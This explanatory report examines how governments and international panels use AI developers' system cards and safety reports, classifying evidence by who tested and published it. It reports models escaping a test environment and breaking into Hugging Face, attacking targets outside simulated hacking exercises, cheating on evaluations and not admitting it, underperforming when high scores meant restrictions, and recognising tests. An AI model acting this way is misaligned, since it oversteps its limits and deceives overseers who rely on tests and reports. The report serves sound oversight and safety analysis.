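# How governments and international bodies use AI developers' system cards and safety reports in their risk assessments

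## What are system cards, and why do governments read them?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes along with a model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and which safeguards the developer applied. Some developers call it a "model card". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all publish them. Governments, parliaments and international expert panels use these cards as evidence when they judge how dangerous AI has become, because much of the information in them is available nowhere else.

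In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed publishing a short document with any trained model that describes its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, applied the idea to dangerous capabilities, and system cards have grown longer since.

### Inside one card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, alongside the model it describes, which was then the most capable OpenAI had broadly released. The card's successor, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November and covers the same threat areas in a slightly different order, so the Astra card is a fair example.

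Much of the system card consists of capability tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement (the model's ability to do AI research). Some tests are written exams, such as a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Others are closer to real work. In one, OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to break in, without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack built from previously unknown flaws, but the specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal greater capabilities.

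The developer then decides whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Each large developer has a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework defines capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this threshold, the first of its models to do so.

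The classification required some judgement. OpenAI describes two targets from its specialists' tests, a browser and the core of an operating system, and it is unclear how many targets count as "many". Irregular, a security company whose results OpenAI includes in the same card, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, which seems right. Still, anyone who writes that Astra "reached Critical" is repeating OpenAI's classification of its own product under its own policy. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

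The decision determines the safeguards. For Astra, they include training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of its reasoning and actions, and limits on who can use which capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would have the advanced cyber capabilities at first. The safeguards chapter is a public summary of a more detailed internal report, which OpenAI's leaders relied on when they approved the launch. OpenAI withholds details that might help attackers.

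Alignment tests check whether the model stays within its instructions and is honest about its work. OpenAI based one of them on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the test, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut on a machine that was off limits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

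That zero contrasts with what outside testers found. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. AISI adds that Astra often noted in its reasoning that the setting might be a simulation, and nobody yet knows how much that influenced its actions. OpenAI told the public in its launch post that Astra exceeded its target "in 0% of cases", but cautions in the card that zero attacks on two planted machines establish little about other settings.

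AISI and Irregular are two of several outside testers in the card. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its own virology questions, and the model scored 57.8%, close to the 55.8% OpenAI reported on the set SecureBio had supplied. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days for its testing. At the highest reasoning effort, it found signs of evaluation awareness, meaning the model could tell it was being tested, in about half of its samples. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Testers and developers do not always agree. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that in the GPT-6.2 card OpenAI's own biology tests show little progress since Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

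Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's card on 9, 22 and 29 September. It corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, removed a chart comparing models and added results from updated alignment tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists many further cards and addenda for variants of the same models. A committee that cites "the Astra card" without a date may be citing text that OpenAI has since changed or removed.

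### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers often say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, rather than saying that it has. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule out the relevant weapons risks but had not established that the model posed them. Reuters reported the same wording from OpenAI in August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Within a month OpenAI said plainly that Astra met the threshold, which is a claim about the model, whereas its earlier statement was about the limits of its own knowledge.

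The biology chapter of the Astra card shows how such a decision is made. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the ability to give meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. Testing this directly would mean watching novices make a pathogen, so OpenAI instead ran four tests of laboratory know-how and set a bar for each based on human experts' scores. Astra scored above the bar on three.

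One of the three tests has 60 questions on practical knowledge that people gain through laboratory work. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, and passed only after OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This adjustment is defensible because a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer, and the adjusted score is meant as an upper bound. OpenAI also suspects that this test and another of the three have become too easy to tell strong models apart. Excluding those two leaves one test on which Astra scored above the threshold and one on which it scored below. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

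Safeguards that a developer applies on this basis are precautionary, meaning that they are there because the tests could not show that the model falls short of the threshold. Astra's "High" label means that the developer has lost the evidence it used to argue that its models were not capable enough to matter. That is a reason to take the label seriously, but it does not mean that someone has measured novices getting closer to a weapon with Astra's help.

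Anthropic's cards contain other judgements that are not new measurements of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its case on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already assessed as very low. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes one assessment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

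### Why public bodies depend on them

Limited access makes it hard for a government to ignore system cards and rely on its own tests. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, observed in an article on in-house evaluations that much of the testing still happens inside the companies, and that some of it can't practically be done any other way.

Developers do not release every model they build. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI kept back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. The public cannot buy access to that model to check this. Developers also hold versions of released models without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that rarely refuse. These versions matter because a tester with an ordinary account may measure refusals instead of the model's underlying ability.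 On the bench-knowledge questions, refusals alone accounted for the difference between 63% and 90%.

Developers also have usage data, their records of what people do with a model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work and flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts, or about 0.06%, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. At Astra's rate, an outsider who ran 500 such tasks would find about 0.3 cases on average.

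Several kinds of public body read the cards, and this report calls what they publish about AI risk "public assessments". The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science by an international panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with shorter Key Updates between editions. AISI reads developers' findings and also contributes some, as it did for the Astra card. Parliamentary committees, such as the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, question developers and outside experts and make recommendations to government. Some officials get information before a model is launched. OpenAI reports in the card for the GPT-5.6 models that it previewed their capabilities to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners.

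### Five source classes

Anyone who cites a finding from a system card should know who ran the test, who decided to publish the result, and whether the developer's permission was needed. The answers divide sources into five classes.

1. The developer's own test or usage data. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks belongs here: OpenAI's records, OpenAI's monitor, OpenAI's write-up.
2. An outside test that the developer reports. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and OpenAI printed the figure in its card.
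3. An outside test that the tester publishes, on access that the developer granted. On 28 September 2026 AISI released results of its own on Astra. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, gives the rate of completed attacks as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is in OpenAI's summary of AISI's key findings.
4. An outside test that uses ordinary public access or open weights, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this in its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran them on its own servers and found that one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards.
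5. Evidence gathered without the developer, such as surveys, trials with users or victims' accounts. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely culprits.

A class 1 finding is a self-report. Findings in classes 3, 4 and 5 are independent measurements, meaning that someone other than the developer both produced and published them. Class 2 findings fall in between, because an outsider did the work but the developer chose what to publish.

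The class number shows whose honesty and competence a claim depends on, not how good the evidence is. OpenAI's two-day attack on a browser is a class 1 finding, but a government would probably learn more about hacking ability from it than from most surveys.

### How a claim loses its class

This information is easily lost. ExploitBench is a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI warned in the card that the score may be inflated, because these old flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got full credit for exploiting a different one it recalled.

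The finding is therefore class 1, and the developer itself attached a caveat. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* states flatly that Astra scored 100 per cent on "a test of exploit-building skill". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the score as "a perfect 100%" in a bullet point, without identifying the tester. Neither statement is false, but because ExploitBench has a public name and leaderboard, a committee clerk who reads the figure in these articles could easily mistake it for a class 4 result, a score awarded by somebody else.

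The same Business Standard article shows that a news report can explain how a score was obtained. It reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It then explains that this figure came from a custom setup that let the model keep its reasoning between moves, and gives the 62.7 per cent from the standard test of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. For ExploitBench, adding "in OpenAI's own test" would have given readers most of the context they needed.

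## How do international scientific reports use what developers publish?

The International AI Safety Report summarises published work for governments, including developers' system cards. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on it, and its writers run no tests of their own. When the report relies on a system card, a company's finding about its own model reaches ministers with the authority of an international panel, so it matters whether they can see that the finding came from the company.

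### Who writes the report

World leaders called for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. According to the Office of the Chair's press release for the latest edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the UK government commissioned the report. Staff at AISI and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. As chair, Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

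A team of more than 30 people drafts the chapters of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists comment on early versions. A combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel (the nominees), to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to adopt, and they make no policy recommendations.

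The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these companies commented on a draft that cites their documents. Asking them makes sense because nobody is better placed to notice when the writers have misdescribed a test. But it also lets the companies argue for gentler wording, and readers of the final report can't tell which comments the writers accepted. One member of the writing group works at Apollo Research, whose tests OpenAI includes in its card for Astra. The report lists all these affiliations.

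The first edition came out in January 2025. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from the field of system safety, describes it as nearly 300 pages long, with contributions from 96 experts. The critique mainly faults the report for concentrating on technical remedies. It also cites the report's point that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments and outside researchers do, which is directly relevant to sourcing.

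The writers began publishing updates between editions because, they argued, the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, an interview from the launch of the 2026 edition. They published the First Key Update, on capabilities and risks, on 15 October 2025 and the second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, and there seems to have been no Key Update since.

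That edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates all the models whose 2026 system cards the previous section described. Some of its statements are now out of date. For example, it states that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyber attack in the real world without human help, but in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while being tested.

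The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the first, leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable models. Outsiders can study bias with an ordinary account, but they often can't study a new model's most dangerous abilities that way, so the narrower scope has probably made the report more dependent on what developers choose to publish.

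### What the asterisk marks

The International AI Safety Report marks some reference numbers with an asterisk. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains at the head of its reference list that an asterisk means either that an AI company published the work, or that the work is a preprint (a paper released before peer review) and at least half of its authors are affiliated with a for-profit AI company. The 2026 edition also uses asterisks, and the works it marks fit the same definition.

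This makes it possible to count how much of a chapter comes from AI companies. The table below counts each work cited in a chapter once, including works cited in boxes, tables and captions. The count for loss of control (scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and nobody can easily regain it) stops where the chapter turns to mitigations. To keep the shares comparable, the last column leaves out mitigations and policy challenges for all three chapters.

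| Chapter of the 2026 edition | Marked works, whole chapter | Marked works, without mitigations and policy challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 32 of 92 (35%) | 30 of 85 (35%) |
| Biological and chemical risks | 18 of 81 (22%) | 15 of 58 (26%) |
| Loss of control | not counted | 11 of 68 (16%) |

Most of the works cited in each chapter are unmarked, so the report is more than a digest of company documents. But a count of works is a poor measure of how much each one matters to the argument. In the biological chapter, Bengio and colleagues cite one Anthropic document in eight places, more than any other work. It is their source for the decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly, and they also cite it in the other two chapters.

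One of the eight citations supports what may be the chapter's most important evidence. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other means, such as internet search. Earlier uplift studies had found little or no effect on tasks related to biological weapons. The chapter then describes a newer study, in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring such a weapon. It cites only the Anthropic document for this study. The sentence doesn't name Anthropic, so to identify the source a reader has to notice the asterisk and match the number to a box elsewhere in the chapter. The finding is class 1 by origin, but most readers will take it for ordinary academic research. The section on biological claims considers whether the study is right.

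The chapter's chart comparing models with human experts on biology and chemistry tests also comes entirely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although its caption names them. By contrast, the chapter's best-known statistic has no asterisk. It comes from a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

The cyber chapter relies even more heavily on company sources in a table on how far AI contributed to recent trends in four kinds of threat, from phishing to the theft of passwords and data. Eleven of the 14 works cited there are marked as company sources, including every work cited for data theft and for the development of new attacks. This is unsurprising, since companies see attacks on their own systems and customers. The writers cautiously judge that AI was probably a secondary factor in both cases. But a government that wanted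 to check those two judgements would find only company evidence cited for them.

The asterisk is a good rule, and few public assessments disclose as much about their sources. It is narrower than the five source classes because it shows who published a work but not whose model the work is about. XBOW, which makes an AI hacking agent, gets an asterisk just as OpenAI does, so a marked work may be one company's test of another company's model.

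A work without an asterisk may still depend on a developer. The edition lists AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of biological molecules, without one, presumably because the company described it in a scientific journal rather than a company publication or preprint. Two studies are also unmarked: an uplift study that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, helped pay for, and the study that supplies the loss-of-control chapter's examples of evaluation awareness. The second study quotes the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which ordinary users can't see, so somebody at OpenAI had to provide it.

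### One finding in eight places

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards to prevent them from helping people develop biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report described those decisions repeatedly over the following months, and its wording changed.

| Where | Who or what "could not rule out" the risk | Are the developers named? | Works cited |
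|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update, main text | Anthropic and OpenAI; Google DeepMind saw an "early warning sign" | Yes | Company documents, marked |
| First Key Update, highlights | Not mentioned | No | None |
| Second Key Update, introduction | The developers' "internal pre-deployment testing" | In a footnote | First Key Update, unmarked |
| 2026 edition, box in the biological chapter | Anthropic; OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence"; Google DeepMind had an early warning alert | Yes | Company documents, marked |
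| 2026 edition, text of the same chapter | "They", meaning the developers | No | Company documents, marked |
| 2026 edition, executive summary | "They", meaning the developers | No | None |
| 2026 edition, list of key developments | "Pre-deployment testing" | No | None |
| Press release | "Pre-deployment testing" | No | None |

The earliest and fullest account, by Bengio and colleagues in October 2025, describes Anthropic's "cannot rule out" decision on Claude Opus 4 and a similar one by OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version that carries out tasks on the web. Google DeepMind instead made a positive finding that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's knowledge was extensive enough to count as an early warning sign.

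Six weeks later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) omitted this difference in *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update*. They wrote that testing at all three companies "could not rule out" the danger, and cited their own First Key Update as evidence. Because an independent team wrote that update, the reference has no asterisk, so the finding appears not to rest on company documents even though it draws on those of three companies. The next sentence, on how the companies responded, does cite company documents. Counting asterisks misses such second-hand citations, so the shares in the earlier table may be somewhat too low.

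In the Second Key Update, it was mainly the word "internal" that showed the developers had done the testing. The 2026 edition's list of key developments omits that word and describes companies acting after "pre-deployment testing could not rule out" the risk. The press release uses almost the same sentence. Either version could easily mislead, because AISI also tests models before release and its staff help run the report's secretariat, so an informed reader might well suppose that government testers had raised the concern. Adding "their own" before "pre-deployment testing" would have prevented this.

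The executive summary attributes the judgement more clearly than the list of key developments printed just before it. It says developers added safeguards "after they could not exclude the possibility" of helping novices, which omits the developers' names but shows that the judgement was theirs. The attribution therefore doesn't simply weaken as the text gets shorter, and quoting the executive summary gives a more accurate account than quoting the list.

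These versions preserve the doubt in the original finding better than they preserve its source. None of them claims that tests had shown the models could help a novice build a weapon. The report's list of key developments says that scientific advances have "heightened concerns about misuse". Transformer's coverage of the launch dropped most of this uncertainty, saying that the advances "have heightened the threat of new biological weapons".

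Other findings lose their attribution in much the same way. The main text of the Second Key Update discusses prompt injection, an attack that slips a model instructions designed to get round its safeguards. It says that attackers with ten attempts still succeed about half the time, and makes clear that AI developers reported the rates. The highlights introduce the finding with "tests show" and don't mention the developers.

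The 2026 edition treats a cyber attack from late 2025 similarly. In the body of the chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer reported" an attacker using its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The summary at the head of the chapter mentions at least one real incident involving partly autonomous AI but doesn't mention a developer. In the list of key developments, where they give no source for the biological finding, they credit the evidence on AI-assisted attacks to "security analyses by AI companies". The executive summary states the same point without a source. The omissions seem unintentional. Different people were probably shortening different pages, with no rule about what a summary had to keep.

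### What the writers say about their evidence

Bengio and colleagues openly acknowledge the weaknesses of their material. They return most often to the "evaluation gap", their term for the fact that a model's performance in pre-release tests is a poor guide to how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

Tests often make models look more useful than they are. The report mentions an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one. The First Key Update gives an example from office work. In 2025 the best models could solve over 60% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, but when researchers put AI agents to work in a simulated software company, the best completed 30% of 175 tasks. Newer models do much better, so these figures now only show how wide the gap between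 test scores and practical usefulness can be.

For dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is at least as worrying as overestimating it. Bengio and colleagues note that outside groups have reportedly given some models better tools and instructions and found greater hacking ability than the tests before release had measured. Evaluation awareness makes this problem worse. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. For biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the danger.

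A government institute that tests a model for a few weeks before its release faces the same gap as the developer.

The second weakness is that developers have incentives to withhold information as proprietary, and they do not publish the full details of how they manage risk. They may also run systems internally that are more capable than any available to outsiders, which, according to the report, widens the gap between developers and outside researchers. Those researchers often lack the computing power and money to study how such systems are trained, even when the methods are known.

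In biology, developers have a more legitimate reason to withhold results. The results of a good experiment might help someone build a weapon, and a researcher who runs or publishes one may break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some developers report their results in detail, some report them briefly, and some withhold them. The international report can only summarise what has been published, so its writers, like other outsiders, cannot tell whether a result was withheld for safety or because it was embarrassing.

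The International AI Safety Report does not treat developers' promises as proof of safety. It says 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that there is little evidence on how well such measures work in practice, partly because so few incidents are reported. It also notes that the European Union, China and the United States have all begun to introduce measures meant to produce more evidence, including requirements to publish model cards. These should give future editions more material to draw on, but much of it will be developers' reports about themselves.

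### The UN panel's report

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the text represents their broad consensus, though no member has to agree with every point. Like the international report, it is a synthesis and does not recommend policy, but it covers far more topics, including education, agriculture, children's rights and the economy.

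The UN report's sourcing is harder to follow. References in the opening chapter are plain numbers, with no asterisk or other sign that a company published the work. The executive summary, which most officials will read first, has no references at all. It mentions "one study" which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This appears to be the same line of research that Bengio and colleagues cite for a doubling time of seven months, without the asterisk that marks company work. Readers of the UN summary can't see that this figure, one of the most influential in the field, came from outside the AI companies, which would have made the claim more credible.

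The panel writes that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed "internally defined risk thresholds". This wording makes clear to governments that the companies set the thresholds themselves. The International AI Safety Report's press release does not make this clear. But the panel's word "exceed" does not cover safeguards applied as a precaution, such as those of 2025.

The two reports are also not independent enough to confirm each other. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the safety report. Both reports use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late. Such overlap is natural in a small field, and the UN panel's wider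 membership probably brought in concerns that the other report had dropped. Still, when both reports repeat a claim about a new model, they may well be relying on the same system card.

The UN panel describes the institutions that could assess AI independently as "embryonic", and says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries can't test developers' claims themselves, so they have an even greater need for international reports to identify the source of each claim. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving topics, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Marking company sources in that report, as the International AI Safety Report already does, would take little work.

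## What does the UK AI Security Institute measure for itself?

AISI runs its own tests, whereas the international panels summarise other people's published research. It is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. For its first two years, it shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025, it published a selection of them in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

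The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the report as a turning point, promising "hard numbers" in place of speculation. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings will inform policy decisions. Most of the numbers are class 3 evidence, from tests that AISI ran itself using access granted by developers.

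### Tasks, experts and graders

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, and the Trends Report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Models took exams in chemistry and biology, wrote laboratory instructions, carried out programming tasks and attacked simulated computer networks. AISI's specialists also tried to get past the models' safeguards, and its researchers surveyed members of the public and ran experiments with them.

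AISI keeps many of its tasks private. For example, its chemistry and biology exams each have over 280 open-ended questions that it has not released. This makes it much less likely that a model has seen the answers in training, a concern OpenAI raised about its own perfect score on ExploitBench.

For comparison, AISI had human experts answer the same exam questions. They averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports models' scores relative to these baselines, which can make them sound higher than they are. For example, the best models beat the biology experts by "up to 60%", which means a score of about 61%. The experts were PhD holders or "equivalent professionals", which could include someone with four years in biosecurity policy. The report doesn't give the number of experts.

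AI models mark many of the answers. AISI says checking these automatic graders remains a significant focus of its work. It also verified some of the laboratory instructions by having people follow them in a real laboratory. But it doesn't name the graders, so readers can't tell whether any company's model marked its own answers.

For hacking, AISI sorts tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. The boundaries are a little loose, since an "apprentice" has less than one year of experience in the report's summary but one to three years in its glossary. AISI also estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of cyber task they can complete half the time, using a method from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. AISI found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. The task lengths are experts' estimates of how long a person would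 need, and nobody seems to have timed people doing the work. If the experts misjudged long tasks more than short ones, the doubling time would be wrong.

### From attempts to a success rate

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so AISI normally runs each task ten times. It calculates each task's success rate, then averages those rates. It also calculates a standard error, which indicates how much the average might change with different tasks of the same kind. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

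Suppose a model attempts five tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0 times. Its success rates are 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0%, which average 50%. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rates spread around the average, is about 41 percentage points. Dividing it by the square root of five, the number of tasks, gives a standard error of about 18 points, so AISI would report 50%, plus or minus 18 percentage points.

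Counting all 50 attempts separately would give a standard error of only 7 points, which is too low because attempts at the same task are so much alike. Another hundred failures on the fifth task would be almost no evidence of how the model would do on a sixth. Adding tasks therefore reduces the standard error much more than adding attempts does. With twenty tasks in the same mix, it falls to about 8 points.

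The AISI method is therefore more cautious, though it still assumes that the tasks are independent. If several depend on the same skill, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Bars showing one standard error either way would also miss the true average about a third of the time, even under good conditions. In the twenty-task example, if one model scored 50% and another 60%, the bars would overlap and the difference could easily be due to chance. AISI warns against reading much into small differences.

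Many of the charts show the best result so far, so their lines never fall. This is a reasonable way to track the most capable systems, but record scores are usually partly due to luck, and the lines show little about ordinary models.

AISI also plots each model at its original release date, even when it tested a later version. This probably overstates the early scores of some models from before 2025 and makes progress since then look slower than it was.

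### Why the scores may be too low, or too high

AISI believes it may be underestimating what models can do. It often can't fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose), and it doesn't give them as much computing time as possible. It also doesn't always build a custom scaffold, the software around a model that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps.

In one experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by 9.8 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that an unimproved scaffold needed. In a later study, AISI found that raising the limit on computing affects both the scores and "how fast the frontier appears to move". Some of the trend in scores over time may therefore come from the budgets that testers choose.

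This is a problem for the government's factsheet, which describes the Trends Report as an authoritative picture of what AI systems "can and cannot currently do". AISI's tests are good evidence of what systems can do but much weaker evidence of what they cannot, because a model that fails a test might have passed with more time or better tools.

Other scores may be too high because of cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI tested five models for this and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. If a test checks only whether the model reached the goal, a model that took a forbidden shortcut gets the same score as one that followed the rules. The Trends Report doesn't discuss the problem, so it is unclear whether cheating affected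 any of its scores.

### Where the figures come from

AISI is the source of 23 of the report's 25 figures. The other two show the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. One uses data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on standard tests, and the other uses data from METR.

Some of AISI's own figures also rely on outside data. AISI compared models' persuasiveness with the computing power used to train them. For closed models whose developers hadn't published that amount, it used estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

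| Evidence in the Trends Report | Who measured it | What came from elsewhere | Source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, biology, cyber and autonomy tests | AISI | Access to closed models | Mostly 3 |
| Tests of safeguards | AISI | Access to closed models; attack data from a public competition | Mostly 3 |
| Persuasion experiments | AISI | Epoch AI's estimates of computing power | 3 or 4 |
| Surveys of UK voters and residents | AISI | Nothing major | 5 |
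| Software tools that let AI agents handle money | AISI | Public listings, including one kept by Anthropic | 5 |
| Open-weight lag | Artificial Analysis and METR | All the test scores | 3 or 4 |

Relying on Epoch AI's estimates probably doesn't affect the conclusion much. The chart spans a ten-thousandfold range of computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. An estimate off by a factor of two would move a point by less than a tenth of the chart's width. AISI also found that persuasiveness rose with size among open models, where it controlled the final stage of training.

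AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones relies entirely on outside data. For each closed model, AISI found the first open model that scored at least as high and counted the months between the two releases. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages, individual lags ranged from 4.3 to 18.2 months, and AISI put the current gap at about four months. On METR's tasks, the current gap was about eight months, which AISI describes as an upper bound. The headline range of "between four and eight months" comes from these two results.

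AISI suggests that the difference may arise because developers trying to catch up concentrate on well-known tests, or because open models do worse on long tasks. The lag also cannot be measured yet for closed models with no open equivalent, so any average of the completed cases will leave out the longest lags.

The report's executive summary attributes the range to "external data", so a minister who reads only that page can still see that AISI didn't measure it. The International AI Safety Report often dropped such attributions from its summaries. AISI's summary is less careful elsewhere, stating that "over a third" of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, although the survey of 2,028 people found 33%.

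### What developers still supply

Most of these tests would be impossible without developers' cooperation. AISI says developers give it access to their models, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. Developers can also refuse, and Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that two of the largest might do so.

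Developers also influence some of what AISI measures. Part of its work on chemistry and biology assesses models against "labs' own risk thresholds". These tests help a government check whether a company has applied its own policy correctly, but they can't show whether the company set the threshold in the right place.

Four of the 37 numbered references in AISI's full report, or about 11%, are publications by OpenAI or Anthropic. In the cyber chapter of the International AI Safety Report, 35% of the references are company works. However, AISI had less need to cite anyone because it was writing up its own tests.

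Two of the four describe safeguards. AISI itself measured how long its experts needed to defeat the safeguards on different models, and found that some had become much stronger against biological misuse. It says this progress followed new measures at several companies, and cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's own descriptions of what they changed.

Another is the only system card the report cites, which appears in its discussion of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance in a test. AISI searched the records of more than 2,700 of its own test runs and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging. It then says that "similar external investigations" had also found no signs of it in models released that year, citing only Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most readers would take "external" to mean external to the developer, but Anthropic is external only to AISI.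 "Anthropic reports the same of its own models" would have been clearer. The evidence is class 1, or class 2 at best.

### What readers cannot check

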